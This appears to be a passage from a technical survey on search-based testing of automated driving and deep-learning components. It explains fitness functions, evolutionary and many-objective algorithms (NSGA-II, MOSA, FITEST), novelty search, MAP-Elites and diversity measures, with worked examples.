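A minimum-distance score is the same whether the tested car causes a collision or another car drives into the back of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, therefore save only collisions that the tested vehicle caused. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives rules for deciding fault. A car that was standing still is not at fault, and neither is one that another vehicle hits from behind, unless it was changing lanes. A car is at fault if it drives into something stationary or closes in on a vehicle ahead, and it is always at fault for contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

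Rules that assign blame for a collision are easy to compute but can hide a failure of the learned component. For example, the tested car is blameless under these rules if its detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car stops suddenly, and the car behind runs into it.

Fault also differs from avoidability, since a careful driver avoids many crashes that someone else would have caused. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tests for this ability. In these tests, another road user starts the conflict and the car has to take urgent evasive action. A score that ignored every crash caused by others would discard the failures these tests are designed to find.

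### Scores for a whole manoeuvre

In a complicated scenario, most runs may not contain the situation the tester wants to examine. Hauer and colleagues use a highway example with ten parameters. The tested car comes up behind a slow vehicle and should move into the middle lane behind a second car, while a third car moves into the same lane behind it. Each of the other three cars has a starting position, a starting time and a target speed, and the tenth parameter sets when the third car changes lanes. The tested car decides when to change lanes, so no choice of parameter ranges can guarantee the right timing.

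They therefore build the score in levels. A run that lacks a required feature gets a large fixed penalty plus a measure of how far it was from having that feature. Only runs with every feature get the signed safety margin. With offsets like theirs and otherwise invented numbers, the scores might be:

| What happened | Score |
|---|---|
| The third car moved over 35 m ahead of the tested car, not behind it | 10,035 |
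| The order was right, but the lane changes were 4 s too far apart | 1,004 |
| Everything was right, and the tested car had at least 12 m to spare | 12 |
| Everything was right, and the tested car came 3 m too close | −3 |

The search minimises the score, first by finding scenarios that produce the manoeuvre and then by making it dangerous. If the tested car does not change lanes, the score includes only a constant penalty for this, because many random scenarios already contain a lane change. The safety margin covers only the lane change, so driving too close a few seconds later would not count against the car.

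Hauer and colleagues offer these pieces as templates, with one for the safety margin and others for the positions of vehicles and the timing of events. They wrote fitness functions for all 24 types of highway collision and near-collision that earlier research had identified from a large study of everyday driving. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) applies the approach to intersections.

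In a companion paper in German, *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) make the larger claim that a properly derived fitness function can be the basis for arguing that testing is complete. Testers would divide the system's task into logical scenarios and search each one for the concrete scenario in which the system behaves worst. If the system stays within its safety margin in that scenario, they would assume that it also does so in every other concrete scenario covered by the same logical scenario.

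The argument holds only if the list of logical scenarios has no important gaps, the margin correctly measures safety, and the search finds the worst case. Hauer and Holzmüller accept that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults. The section on what a completed campaign can show discusses whether the argument holds.

They also point out that the margin rewards excessive caution. A system with the best score would always keep the greatest possible distance, and in dense traffic it might never find a gap large enough to change lanes. Their remedy is a second search, with a different score, for the largest gap that the system does not enter.

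## Choosing the next scenarios by evolutionary search

A fitness function ranks scenarios that have already run. To choose new ones, most of the search studies described so far use evolutionary search, which builds scenarios out of the best earlier ones. This is better than random sampling only if scenarios that resemble a dangerous one, or combine parts of two dangerous ones, are more likely than random scenarios to be dangerous.

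### The genetic algorithm

The most common evolutionary method is the genetic algorithm. It goes through these steps:

1. Draw an initial population of scenarios from the search space.
2. Run each one in the simulator and compute its score.
3. Select parents, favouring those with better scores. A tournament does this by drawing a few scenarios at random and taking the best.
4. Cross over pairs of parents, which means mixing their parameter values to make children.
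5. Mutate the children by changing some of their values at random, usually by a small amount.
6. Run and score the children, and form the next population.
7. Go back to step 3 until the test budget runs out.

A scenario that failed in an early generation is still a failure, even if the last population no longer contains it. Sorokin and colleagues therefore count the failures from all generations in their valet-parking study.

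They draw the initial population by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are scenarios and uses each slice once. For example, if there are 40 scenarios and the pedestrian can set off between 0 and 5 seconds, each eighth of a second contains the start time for one scenario. Random draws would leave some slices empty and put several scenarios in others.

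For a fixed number of runs, a larger population leaves fewer generations. Sorokin and colleagues ran 40 scenarios in each of 50 generations, or 2,000 runs, which takes about five and a half hours at ten seconds per run. With the same number of runs, a population of 200 would allow only ten generations, so the search would start with a broad sample but have little time to improve on it. A population of ten would allow 200 generations, but ten scenarios soon come to resemble one another, and the search may settle on the first weakness it finds.

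The mutation rate is the chance that each value in a child changes. Sorokin and colleagues set it to 1/3, so on average one of the three parameters changes. A higher rate explores more widely but preserves less of what made the parents dangerous, while a lower rate produces more copies. Their crossover rate was 0.6, which leaves 40% of children as plain copies of a parent before mutation. Mutation leaves all three values unchanged in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of children, so about 12% of all children would exactly repeat an earlier scenario. These duplicates are worth removing before simulation.

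Running the search longer doesn't always help. In preliminary runs, going beyond 50 generations did not significantly improve how well the search covered the failure region.

### Evolution strategies and particle swarms

Other population methods differ mainly in how they use the scores. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, by Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, describes Deeper, a tool that generates roads for testing a lane-keeping system. Deeper applies four of these methods to the same problem, which allows a comparison. The system under test is the BeamNG simulator's built-in driving agent, which uses a neural network to turn camera images into steering angles. Each scenario is a road defined by control points, and its score is the lane margin.

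Deeper's genetic algorithm has a population of 70 roads and uses tournaments of three. Crossover cuts the control points of each of two roads into two parts and swaps the second parts. Mutation moves one control point along one axis. After either operation, the tool checks that the new road is valid. For crossover, it tries up to five cutting points before keeping the parents. Crossover helped little because the valid roads were so similar that their children tended to be either much like the parents or invalid. Moghadam and colleagues therefore set the crossover rate to 0.3 and the mutation rate to 0.7, whereas Sorokin and colleagues relied more on crossover.

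An evolution strategy copies parents regardless of their scores, then uses the scores to decide which scenarios survive. Its two standard forms are written (μ + λ) and (μ, λ), where μ is the population size and λ is the number of children. Deeper's (μ + λ) version produces 30 children from 70 parents and selects the 70 survivors from all 100 roads. Its (μ, λ) version discards all the parents and selects the 70 survivors from 100 children. A good road can therefore last many generations in the first version but only one in the second.

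Particle swarm optimisation has no parents or children. Each candidate scenario, called a particle, moves through the search space. Its velocity changes after each run according to the best scenario it has visited itself and the best that any particle has found:

new velocity = *w v* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)

Here *x* is the particle's position, *v* its current velocity, *p* its own best position and *g* the swarm's best. The weights *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Deeper sets *w* to 0.8 and both *c*₁ and *c*₂ to 2.

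In an invented valet parking example, the search varies only the car's speed. A particle is at 2.0 m/s with a velocity of 0.1, its own best speed was 2.2 and the swarm's best was 2.6. If *r*₁ is 0.5 and *r*₂ is 0.25, the new velocity is 0.08 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.58, and the next scenario has a speed of 2.58 m/s. A larger *w* keeps particles moving in their old direction, which helps them explore but can carry them past a small failure region.

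Moghadam and colleagues tested Deeper in two settings. In the first, each tool had five hours, the car had no speed limit, and a failure meant that more than 95% of the car was outside its lane. Each of the five runs with (μ + λ) found more failures than any run of the eight other generators, which included Deeper's other algorithms and four rival tools. The second setting allowed two hours, limited the car to 70 km/h and lowered the threshold to 85%. In this setting, the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm did somewhat better than (μ + λ) over ten runs each, though the difference could be due to chance.

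The comparison with the rival tools is not quite fair, because a tenth of Deeper's pool of starting roads came from an earlier five-hour search that did not count towards its time budget. The comparison among Deeper's new algorithms is sounder, since they all started from the same pool. Their order changed with the time limit and the definition of failure, so a tester has no reason to expect one algorithm to be best everywhere. A count of failures also doesn't measure how much they differ. In both settings, the failing stretches of road found by Frenetic, one of the rivals, were more varied than those from any of Deeper's new algorithms.

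### Sorting by two scores: NSGA-II

Deeper's four algorithms need a single score for each road, but the valet-parking study uses two, one for distance and one for speed. A weighted sum could combine them, but it would have the drawbacks described in the previous section. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, keeps the scores separate. It ranks runs by dominance, where one run dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

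This example follows one generation with invented scores. For simplicity, the first score is the plain distance in metres, not the adapted distance from the study. The second is the negative of the car's speed, in metres per second, at the moment of closest approach. For both scores, lower values mean more danger.

| Run | Distance | Minus speed | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.0 | no run | first |
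| B | 0.9 | −2.2 | no run | first |
| C | 1.0 | −0.8 | A, B and D | third |
| D | 0.6 | −1.0 | A | second |

A came closer to the pedestrian than B, but B was faster, so neither dominates the other. They form the first front, which is the Pareto front of these four runs. A dominates D, which was as fast but further from the pedestrian. With A and B set aside, no remaining run dominates D, so D forms the second front. C forms the third.

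NSGA-II then selects parents by binary tournament, as *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) also does in a test of valet parking. Of two runs drawn at random, the one on the better front wins. Suppose that A and B become parents, with these invented parameters:

| Scenario | Car's speed (m/s) | Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Pedestrian's start (s) |
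|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Parent B | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Child after crossover | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Child after mutation | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The child takes the car's speed from B and both of the pedestrian's values from A. Mutation then moves the start 0.3 seconds earlier. If the simulator returns scores of 0.5 and −2.3 for the child, the child dominates B, C and D but not A, which was 10 centimetres closer. The first front is then A and the child, the second is B and D, and the third is again C. Only four can stay, so C drops out. The real algorithm would breed four children at this step and keep the best four of all eight runs.

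When only part of a front fits into the next population, NSGA-II keeps the runs with the largest crowding distance, which measures how far a run's scores are from those of its neighbours. NSGA-II sorts the front by each score, takes the gap between the run's two neighbours and divides it by the front's range for that score. The crowding distance is the sum over all scores. NSGA-II always selects the runs at the ends of the front first. Suppose a front's four runs have distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 metres and speeds of 1.0, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.2 m/s. The second run's crowding distance is 0.3/0.6 + 0.8/1.2, or about 1.17, and the third's is 0.5/0.6 + 1.1/1.2 = 1.75. If only three places are left, NSGA-II drops the second run.

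This rule spreads out the scores, but not necessarily the scenarios. Two very different encounters can end with the same distance and speed, and NSGA-II would then treat one of them as redundant. The next section covers methods that try to correct this by rewarding new kinds of scenario.

Keeping the ends of the front has another drawback. If a car stops correctly 5 centimetres from the pedestrian, that run stays on the first front until a car in another run comes closer, and the search keeps using it as a parent for new scenarios. This is one reason *OpenSBT* checks separately whether a run was critical.

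### When there are too many scores

Dominance becomes less effective at ranking runs as the number of scores grows. If two runs have *m* unrelated scores without ties, the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^*m*. That is 50% for two scores, 25% for three, about 0.2% for ten and one in 67 million for 27. Real scores are often related, which makes dominance more common than this, but with dozens of requirements nearly every run still lands on the first front, so crowding distance decides most of the selection.

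Crowding distance can also work poorly with three or more scores. With two scores, sorting a front by one also sorts it by the other in reverse, so a run has the same neighbours on both. With three, a run's neighbours on one score may be far from it on the others. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that because of this, NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to find the whole Pareto front on a simple benchmark with three or more objectives, even with a large population. A modified crowding distance removes the difficulty, according to *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024).

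Even a perfect Pareto front may be the wrong goal for a tester. It shows the best compromises between objectives, but a tester with 27 requirements wants to find, for each requirement, a scenario that violates it. A scenario that comes fairly close to violating several requirements can be on the front without violating any of them.

Annibale Panichella and colleagues designed MOSA, the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm, for this kind of goal. They wrote it for ordinary programs, where each branch of the code is an objective and a test meets the objective by executing the branch. FITEST is a later version for driving systems. Both go through these steps:

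1. List the objectives, each with a score and a threshold at which it counts as met.
2. Run an initial population of scenarios.
3. For each objective that a run has met, store the best such run in an archive and take the objective off the list.
4. Breed children by crossover and mutation, run them, and update the archive and the list in the same way.
5. From the parents and children together, pick the run closest to meeting each objective still on the list. FITEST uses only these runs as the next population. MOSA adds others, front by front, until the population is back to its fixed size.
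6. Return to step 4 until the list is empty or the time is up. The archive is the finished test suite.

The rule in step 5 is the main change from NSGA-II. As *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (2019) explains, the best test for each unmet target gets the top rank however it compares with the other tests. Consider three runs of a network that marks points on a face, with invented errors for three points and a threshold of 0.05:

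| Run | Error at first point | Error at second point | Error at third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Q | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| R | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.011 |

None of the three runs dominates another, so NSGA-II puts them all on the first front. MOSA gives the top rank to P, which is closest to the threshold for the first and third points, and to Q, which is closest for the second. R isn't closest for any point, so FITEST would drop it, though MOSA might still keep it to fill the population.

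The threshold determines when the search stops working on an objective, and the tester has to set one for every score. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) avoids this with a small change to NSGA-II's crowding step, which preserves the best run for each objective.

### FITEST on conflicting driving functions

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST to find failures that arise when driving functions conflict. The industrial system under test had four functions: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component decided which function's command reached the brakes, throttle and steering. If cruise control commands the car to accelerate while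 pedestrian protection commands it to brake, choosing the wrong command can cause a collision even though pedestrian protection issued the right one.

The search had one objective for each combination of a branch in the integration component and a safety requirement. Each score ran from 3 down to 0:

| Score | What the run achieved |
|---|---|
| above 2 | It did not reach the branch |
| above 1, up to 2 | It reached the branch, but the component did not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
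| above 0, up to 1 | The component did so, but the car still met the requirement |
| 0 | The car violated the requirement |

After 12 hours, FITEST with these scores found an average of 5.9 failures in one version of the system and 7.2 in another. Without the middle stage, which looks for unsafe overriding, it found 2.1 and 2.8. With branch coverage as its only goal, it found 0.4 and 1.8. All three set-ups reached every branch, so complete branch coverage was a poor indicator of how many failures the tests had found. Engineers at IEE, which built the system, reviewed four randomly chosen failures and had not known about any of them.

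The algorithm was the same throughout, so these results support the scores but can't show whether FITEST is better than MOSA. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues shrank the population because, in a preliminary trial, MOSA with its usual population of 50 took more than 24 hours to complete ten generations.

### Twenty-seven points on a face

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) later compared the two on IEE's facial key-point network in *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*. Each of the 27 key points was a separate objective, and the search could vary the face model and three head angles. It met an objective by finding an image in which the network misplaced that point by at least 5% of the face's height or width, whichever was larger. IEE chose this threshold because it considered larger errors critical.

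The network's mean error on 2,738 held-out images was 1.8%, well under the threshold. Yet in two-hour searches, repeated 20 times for each algorithm, the many-objective methods found bad errors for an average of more than 93% of the points, or about 25 of the 27, and some runs found them for all 27. Random search found bad errors for 41%, or about 11 points.

The gap between 93% and 41% probably overstates the benefit of the search. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a random search that draws a new set of 27 images each time and keeps only the best set, while MOSA's archive keeps the best image for each point over the whole two hours. A random search with the same kind of archive would be a fairer comparison, and it would be very unlikely to score below 41%, because it would keep useful images from every set.

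The 93% counts every point for which the search found at least one bad image, however rare such images are, so it is not a failure rate. Many of the errors were also unavoidable, for example because a shadow hid the point, and retraining would not fix them. The search still showed where the network was weak. Four of the five worst points were on the mouth, whose shape varies more than that of other features. The fifth was visible in only 79% of the training images, compared with 84% for the matching point on the other side of the face. IEE has since added more varied faces to its training data and doubled the number of hidden layers in the network. After the search, the study also looked for rules that describe when the errors occur, which the section on confirming failures covers.

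MOSA also beat FITEST. A random MOSA run would do better than a random FITEST run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to FITEST's shrinking population, which leaves it fewer different scenarios to breed from. But each image took only about six seconds to generate, whereas FITEST was designed for simulations that can take minutes. When there is time for only a few hundred simulations, a smaller population allows more generations and could still be the better choice.

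### Current tools and results

These algorithms are still in use. *Search-based Hyperparameter Tuning for Python Unit Test Generation* (2025) calls DynaMOSA, MOSA's successor, state of the art for unit tests of ordinary programs. DynaMOSA pursues a branch only once the tests have reached the code that leads to it. Requirements for a driving system seldom depend on one another in this way, so DynaMOSA's advantage may not carry over. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) chose the original MOSA for another kind of learned system, agents that learn by trial and error, because testers would often need more than three fitness functions.

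Testers no longer have to write the search algorithms themselves. *OpenSBT* builds on pymoo, a Python library that includes NSGA-II, and lets users change the algorithm without rebuilding the scenario, the scores or the connection to the simulator. Engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO used OpenSBT to compare several evolutionary algorithms, including a particle swarm, on an emergency braking system.

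Drivora (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), which is built on the open-source simulator CARLA, also includes 12 driving systems to test and five published test methods. Evolutionary search suits parallel computing because the scenarios within a generation don't depend on one another, and Drivora's throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators running at once. In one demonstration, a driving system based on a vision-language model stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another, three cars controlled by the same system blocked one another. Cheng and colleagues present these as examples and have yet to compare the systems and methods systematically.

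A test with only one automated car could not have produced that deadlock. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present EVITA, a multi-objective search for scenarios that cause many different interactions between automated vehicles. The search also keeps each scenario as simple as possible, which should make the failures easier to understand.

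Recent evidence also supports Pareto sorting when testers want to see the compromises. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input disturbances that badly degrade a system's performance while changing the input as little as possible. A tester needs the whole front because it shows how much damage each level of disturbance can do. In one case, the Pareto-guided search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it recovered the front, against 0.557 for a greedy search on a single combined score and 0.510 for random search. *TESTNAV* links the advantage to broad fronts, where a search guided by one combined score misses many of the compromises.

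## Searching for different kinds of failure

The crowding distance in NSGA-II spreads out the scores of the runs it keeps, but runs with different scores can still fail for the same reason. Chen and colleagues measured how repetitive a search can become by running 1,600 scenarios against the driving system Baidu Apollo with AV-Fuzzer, a genetic algorithm that favours scenarios where vehicles nearly collide. Over three repeats, it found an average of 302 collisions but only five types of collision.

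The repetition arises because the algorithm breeds new scenarios mostly from those that score best. A scenario that ends in a near miss is often chosen as a parent, and its descendants soon fill the population. Scenarios with a different hazard score worse if they haven't yet come close to a collision, so they drop out, even when a few more changes would have caused a crash.

Finding the same collision 300 times helps a developer little more than finding it once. If every collision happens because the car brakes too late when another car cuts in, a single repair may remove them all, and the search has revealed no other weaknesses. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests of agents trained by trial and error should look for varied faults instead of as many as possible. Varied faults are more useful for improving the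 agent and for judging what range of wrong decisions it can make. Similar failures help outline a failure region, but a tester can collect them later by varying the first one.

### Novelty search

Novelty search drops the failure score altogether and rewards each run for behaving unlike earlier ones. The tester first chooses a few numbers that describe behaviour, such as when the car braked and where it stopped. The search then goes through these steps:

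1. Run a random population of scenarios and record the behaviour in each.
2. Compute each run's novelty, which is its average distance from the *k* most similar runs in an archive of earlier tests and in the current population.
3. Add some runs to the archive, either the most novel ones or a random selection.
4. Breed children from the most novel runs, run them, and go back to step 2 until the test budget runs out.
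5. Use the test oracle to pick out the failures.

In the notation of *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), slightly simplified, the novelty of a run *x* is

(1/*k*) Σ dist(*b*(*x*), *b*(*v*ᵢ)),

where *b* is the description of behaviour and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the *k* nearest runs. Suppose that a tester describes valet-parking runs only by how long the car took to brake after the pedestrian appeared, and that the earlier runs took 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0 seconds. With *k* = 2, a new run at 0.5 seconds has a novelty of (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. A run at 1.4 seconds has a novelty of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7, so it becomes a parent first, whichever run came closer to the pedestrian. The archive stops the search from drifting back to behaviour that it has already explored.

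Novelty search began as a way to solve problems on which an ordinary score misleads the search. For example, a robot that scores better for moving closer to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end beside the exit. Lehman and Stanley (2011) found in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search did significantly better than a search for the goal itself, in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

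Novelty search is also an option when a test returns only a pass or a fail because, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, it needs no measure of how close a run came to failing. However, it rewards harmless new behaviour as much as dangerous new behaviour. A car can drive slowly in many ways, and a search that explores them all may use up its budget without finding a failure. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search performs poorly when a task puts too few limits on behaviour.

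### Keeping the best test in each cell of a map

MAP-Elites keeps the failure score but restricts which tests compete. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described the algorithm for design problems such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. For testing, the user picks a few readable features and divides each into intervals, which gives a map of cells. The search then works as follows:

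1. Run some initial tests and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two share a cell, keep the one closer to failure.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its test.
3. Run the new test and find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the test already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to learned components. The tool finds a test's position along each axis by multiplying the feature's value by a constant and rounding down. In an invented example, the features are a road's number of turns, multiplied by 0.5, and the radius of its tightest bend in metres, multiplied by 0.05. A road with three turns and a tightest radius of 35 metres gets 1.5 and 1.75, which round down to cell (1, 1). The score is the lane margin in metres, and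 a negative margin is a failure.

| Road | Mutated from | Turns | Tightest radius (m) | Lane margin (m) | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | (0, 2) | stored |
| B | – | 3 | 35 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | stored |
| C | – | 2 | 30 | 0.2 | (1, 1) | replaces B |
| D | C | 3 | 18 | −0.3 | (1, 0) | stored, a failure |
| E | D | 3 | 15 | −0.1 | (1, 0) | discarded, though it fails |
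| F | A | 2 | 48 | 0.7 | (1, 2) | stored |
| G | F | 4 | 42 | −0.2 | (2, 2) | stored, a failure |

The finished map has nine cells:

| Tightest radius | 0–1 turns | 2–3 turns | 4–5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 m | empty | D: −0.3 | empty |
| 20 to under 40 m | empty | C: 0.2 | empty |
| 40 to under 60 m | A: 0.9 | F: 0.7 | G: −0.2 |

MAP-Elites kept F, an easy road, because its cell was empty, and F led to G, where the car leaves its lane on a series of gentle bends. A search guided only by the lane margin would have bred from C, D and E instead and collected more roads with tight bends.

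The map has two limits. Each cell holds only one test, so if the car ran off to the left on D and to the right on E, the map would lose the second kind of failure. A cell may also be empty either because the search missed such tests or because none exist, as Mouret and Clune note. This ambiguity matters when testers use the map to measure coverage, as a later section discusses.

To choose features for a classifier of handwritten digits, three of the DeepHyperion researchers labelled 630 images and settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a measurement to match each label. The number of light pixels correlated at 0.67 with their boldness ratings, but their best measurement of smoothness reached only 0.05. In a pilot, pairs of assessors had given similar ratings for smoothness only 66% of the time, so the researchers dropped that feature.

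The maps showed that thin digits leaning to the left were very likely to fool a classifier with 99.8% accuracy on ordinary test images. For a lane-keeping network, a map of the road's number of turns against its tightest radius showed no region where failure was very likely, but a map of the car's average distance from the lane's centre against the variation in its steering did. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of behaviour may therefore characterise failures better than features of the road. But a car that drives far from the lane's centre is already close to failing, so the second map partly repeats what the score measures. It describes how the car drives when it fails, and a developer would still have to find out which roads make it drive that way.

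### Pairs on either side of the boundary

A failure on a digit that no person could read is of little interest. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) therefore searched for the boundary where a component starts to fail. Each candidate in their tool, DeepJanus, is a pair of similar inputs, and the goal is to find a pair in which one passes and the other fails.

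The search starts from inputs that the component handles correctly. It copies each one and mutates the copy to make a pair. Two scores then guide NSGA-II. The first is the product of the two inputs' margins if that product is positive, and −1 otherwise. Two roads with lane margins of 0.6 and 0.2 metres score 0.12, while margins of 0.6 and −0.1 score −1, the best possible value, because the pair now straddles the boundary. The second score, which the search maximises, is

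(distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − *k* × (distance between the two inputs).

This rewards pairs that are unlike earlier pairs but whose two members are alike. In early trials without the first term, the search got stuck in a tiny part of the boundary. (Whether added variety also helps NSGA-II to cover failures better than random testing is a question for a later section.)

A pair on the boundary enters the archive if it is far enough from every pair already there. If it is too close to one, the archive keeps whichever of the two has more similar members. To escape dead ends, the search also replaces some of the worst pairs in each generation with new ones, preferably made from starting inputs that haven't yet led to the boundary.

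Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each of two components, with ten runs on each version. One component was a digit classifier, whose two versions had accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. People looked at 90 images from each version's boundary that the classifier had misread, and recognised the intended digit in 69 from the good version and 82 from the poor one. The good classifier's failures were harder to read, but most were still genuine errors.

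The poor lane-keeping network was trained on a single wavy road, and the good one on that road plus 30 varied roads. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend met American design guidelines for the car's speed. Of the failing roads at the boundary, 56 of the 229 found for the poor network were valid, compared with only one of the 142 found for the good network. Every test took place on a clear day.

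DeepJanus also measures how far the boundary lies from an easy reference input, such as a straight road. This distance was less informative. The misread digits were on average only 2.6% further from the reference for the good classifier than for the poor one, even though the classifiers differed by 15 points in accuracy.

### Conflicts, interactions and repelling particles

Three methods from 2026 search for varied failures when testing complete driving systems in traffic. Chen and colleagues first use a genetic algorithm to find scenarios with many conflicts, which are easier to find than crashes. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. To create conflicts, the algorithm speeds up or slows down other vehicles that would cross the tested car's path up to 15 seconds too early or too late. After five rounds, a second stage takes the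 scenario with the most conflicts and spends five more rounds trying to turn them into collisions. Since one scenario can contain several conflicts, it can lead to several kinds of crash.

Under the same conditions as AV-Fuzzer, this method found an average of 310 collisions of 11 types. MOSAT, which mutates whole driving manoeuvres, found 266 collisions of nine types. Without its first stage, the new method found 197 collisions of seven types. With random mutations in place of the targeted ones as well, it found 123 collisions of four types, so both parts of the method seem to matter. MOSAT found its first collision after seven scenarios, compared with 12 for the new method, and might suit a tester who can run only a few scenarios. The comparison used one straight road with two other vehicles.

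EVITA, the multi-vehicle search by Cavaleri and colleagues, records an interaction when a car changes its planned path, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign. It sorts these changes into eight directions, such as forward or back-left, and counts the changes in each. A scenario's diversity score is the distance between its counts and the most similar counts from any earlier scenario.

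Because the score uses raw counts, it can favour repetition of the same manoeuvre over a new one. Suppose an earlier scenario had ten changes to the left. A new one with 20 changes to the left gets a score of 10, while one with ten to the left and three to the right gets only 3. Despite this, in ten repeats on each of five highway and suburban road layouts, EVITA produced more varied interactions and more kinds of collision than DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules.

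PtoP, presented by Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *From Particles to Perils*, spreads traffic over several hazardous areas. It first draws random candidate scenarios and picks the one furthest from all those it has already run. Then it adjusts the starting positions by Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a set of particles together. Each particle *x* holds the position and heading of one road user relative to the tested car. At each step, particle *i* moves in the direction

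(1/*N*) Σⱼ [*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) τ∇*h*(*x*ⱼ) + β∇ⱼ*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ)].

Here *N* is the number of particles, and *h* is the hazard predicted by a model fitted to earlier runs. The function *k* is 1 for two identical particles and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term pulls the particle towards greater hazard, and the second pushes it away from its neighbours. The constants τ and β set the strength of the pull and the push. When Liang and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 5, the particles collapsed into one area.

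The push separates road users within a scenario, so the variety between scenarios has to come mostly from the first step. An experiment in a small simulated town supports this. Without the first step, the average distance between the starting conditions of failing scenarios fell from 0.331 to 0.301, about the same as for rival methods. The share of the map's starting points that appeared in failing scenarios fell only slightly, from 31.2% to 29.7%.

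### What counts as different

These methods measure variety in different ways, and the choice can change which one looks best. Two comparisons on Apollo show this:

| Tools compared | Measure of variety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EVITA and DoppelTest | Kinds of change in planned paths | DoppelTest slightly ahead |
| EVITA and DoppelTest | Kinds of collision, by point, speed and angle of impact | EVITA 14, DoppelTest 4 |
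| PtoP and KING, small town | Distance between starting conditions | PtoP 0.331, KING 0.302 |
| PtoP and KING, small town | Share of the map's road points that traffic passed through | PtoP 51.4%, KING 53.7% |

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions, but in their Apollo results DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions and far fewer kinds of collision. In all four simulated towns that Liang and colleagues used, KING, which steers the surrounding traffic during the run, covered more of the road than PtoP, while PtoP led on the distance between starting conditions.

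The distance between inputs is easy to compute, but it can count irrelevant changes. Each of PtoP's scenarios has 20 other road users. If a tester moves 19 of them but not the cyclist who causes the crash, the new scenario is far from the original by this measure, even though the crash is the same.

Features are easier to interpret, but they favour a search designed around them. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus on the lane-keeping network, with ten runs of ten hours each. On the map of lane position against steering variation, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53 cells and DeepJanus in about five. However, DeepHyperion is designed to fill that map, while DeepJanus searches for pairs at the boundary and rejects those too similar to earlier ones. The result shows that DeepHyperion works as intended, but it is weak evidence that DeepJanus misses important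 failures.

The cause of a failure matters most to a developer but is the hardest thing to measure. Chen and colleagues sorted collisions into types by hand, according to how the vehicles moved. In one type, a car starts to merge into the tested car's lane and then turns back. In another, the car completes the lane change but drives more slowly than the tested car. The tested car brakes too late in both, so a single fault could explain the two types. Different faults can also produce the same crash, such as a detector that misses a car and a planner that misjudges its speed. To count causes, a developer would have to trace each collision to a fault, or repair one fault and see which collisions disappear.

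## Reducing the number of expensive simulations

Most of the searches described so far simulate every scenario they consider, which quickly becomes infeasible when the simulator is slow. A million runs would take about four months at ten seconds each, as in the valet-parking study, and nine and a half years at five minutes each. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin et al., 2023) describes an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation. Testers can therefore usually run only hundreds or thousands of simulations, and sometimes only a few dozen.

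### Searching on a cheap model

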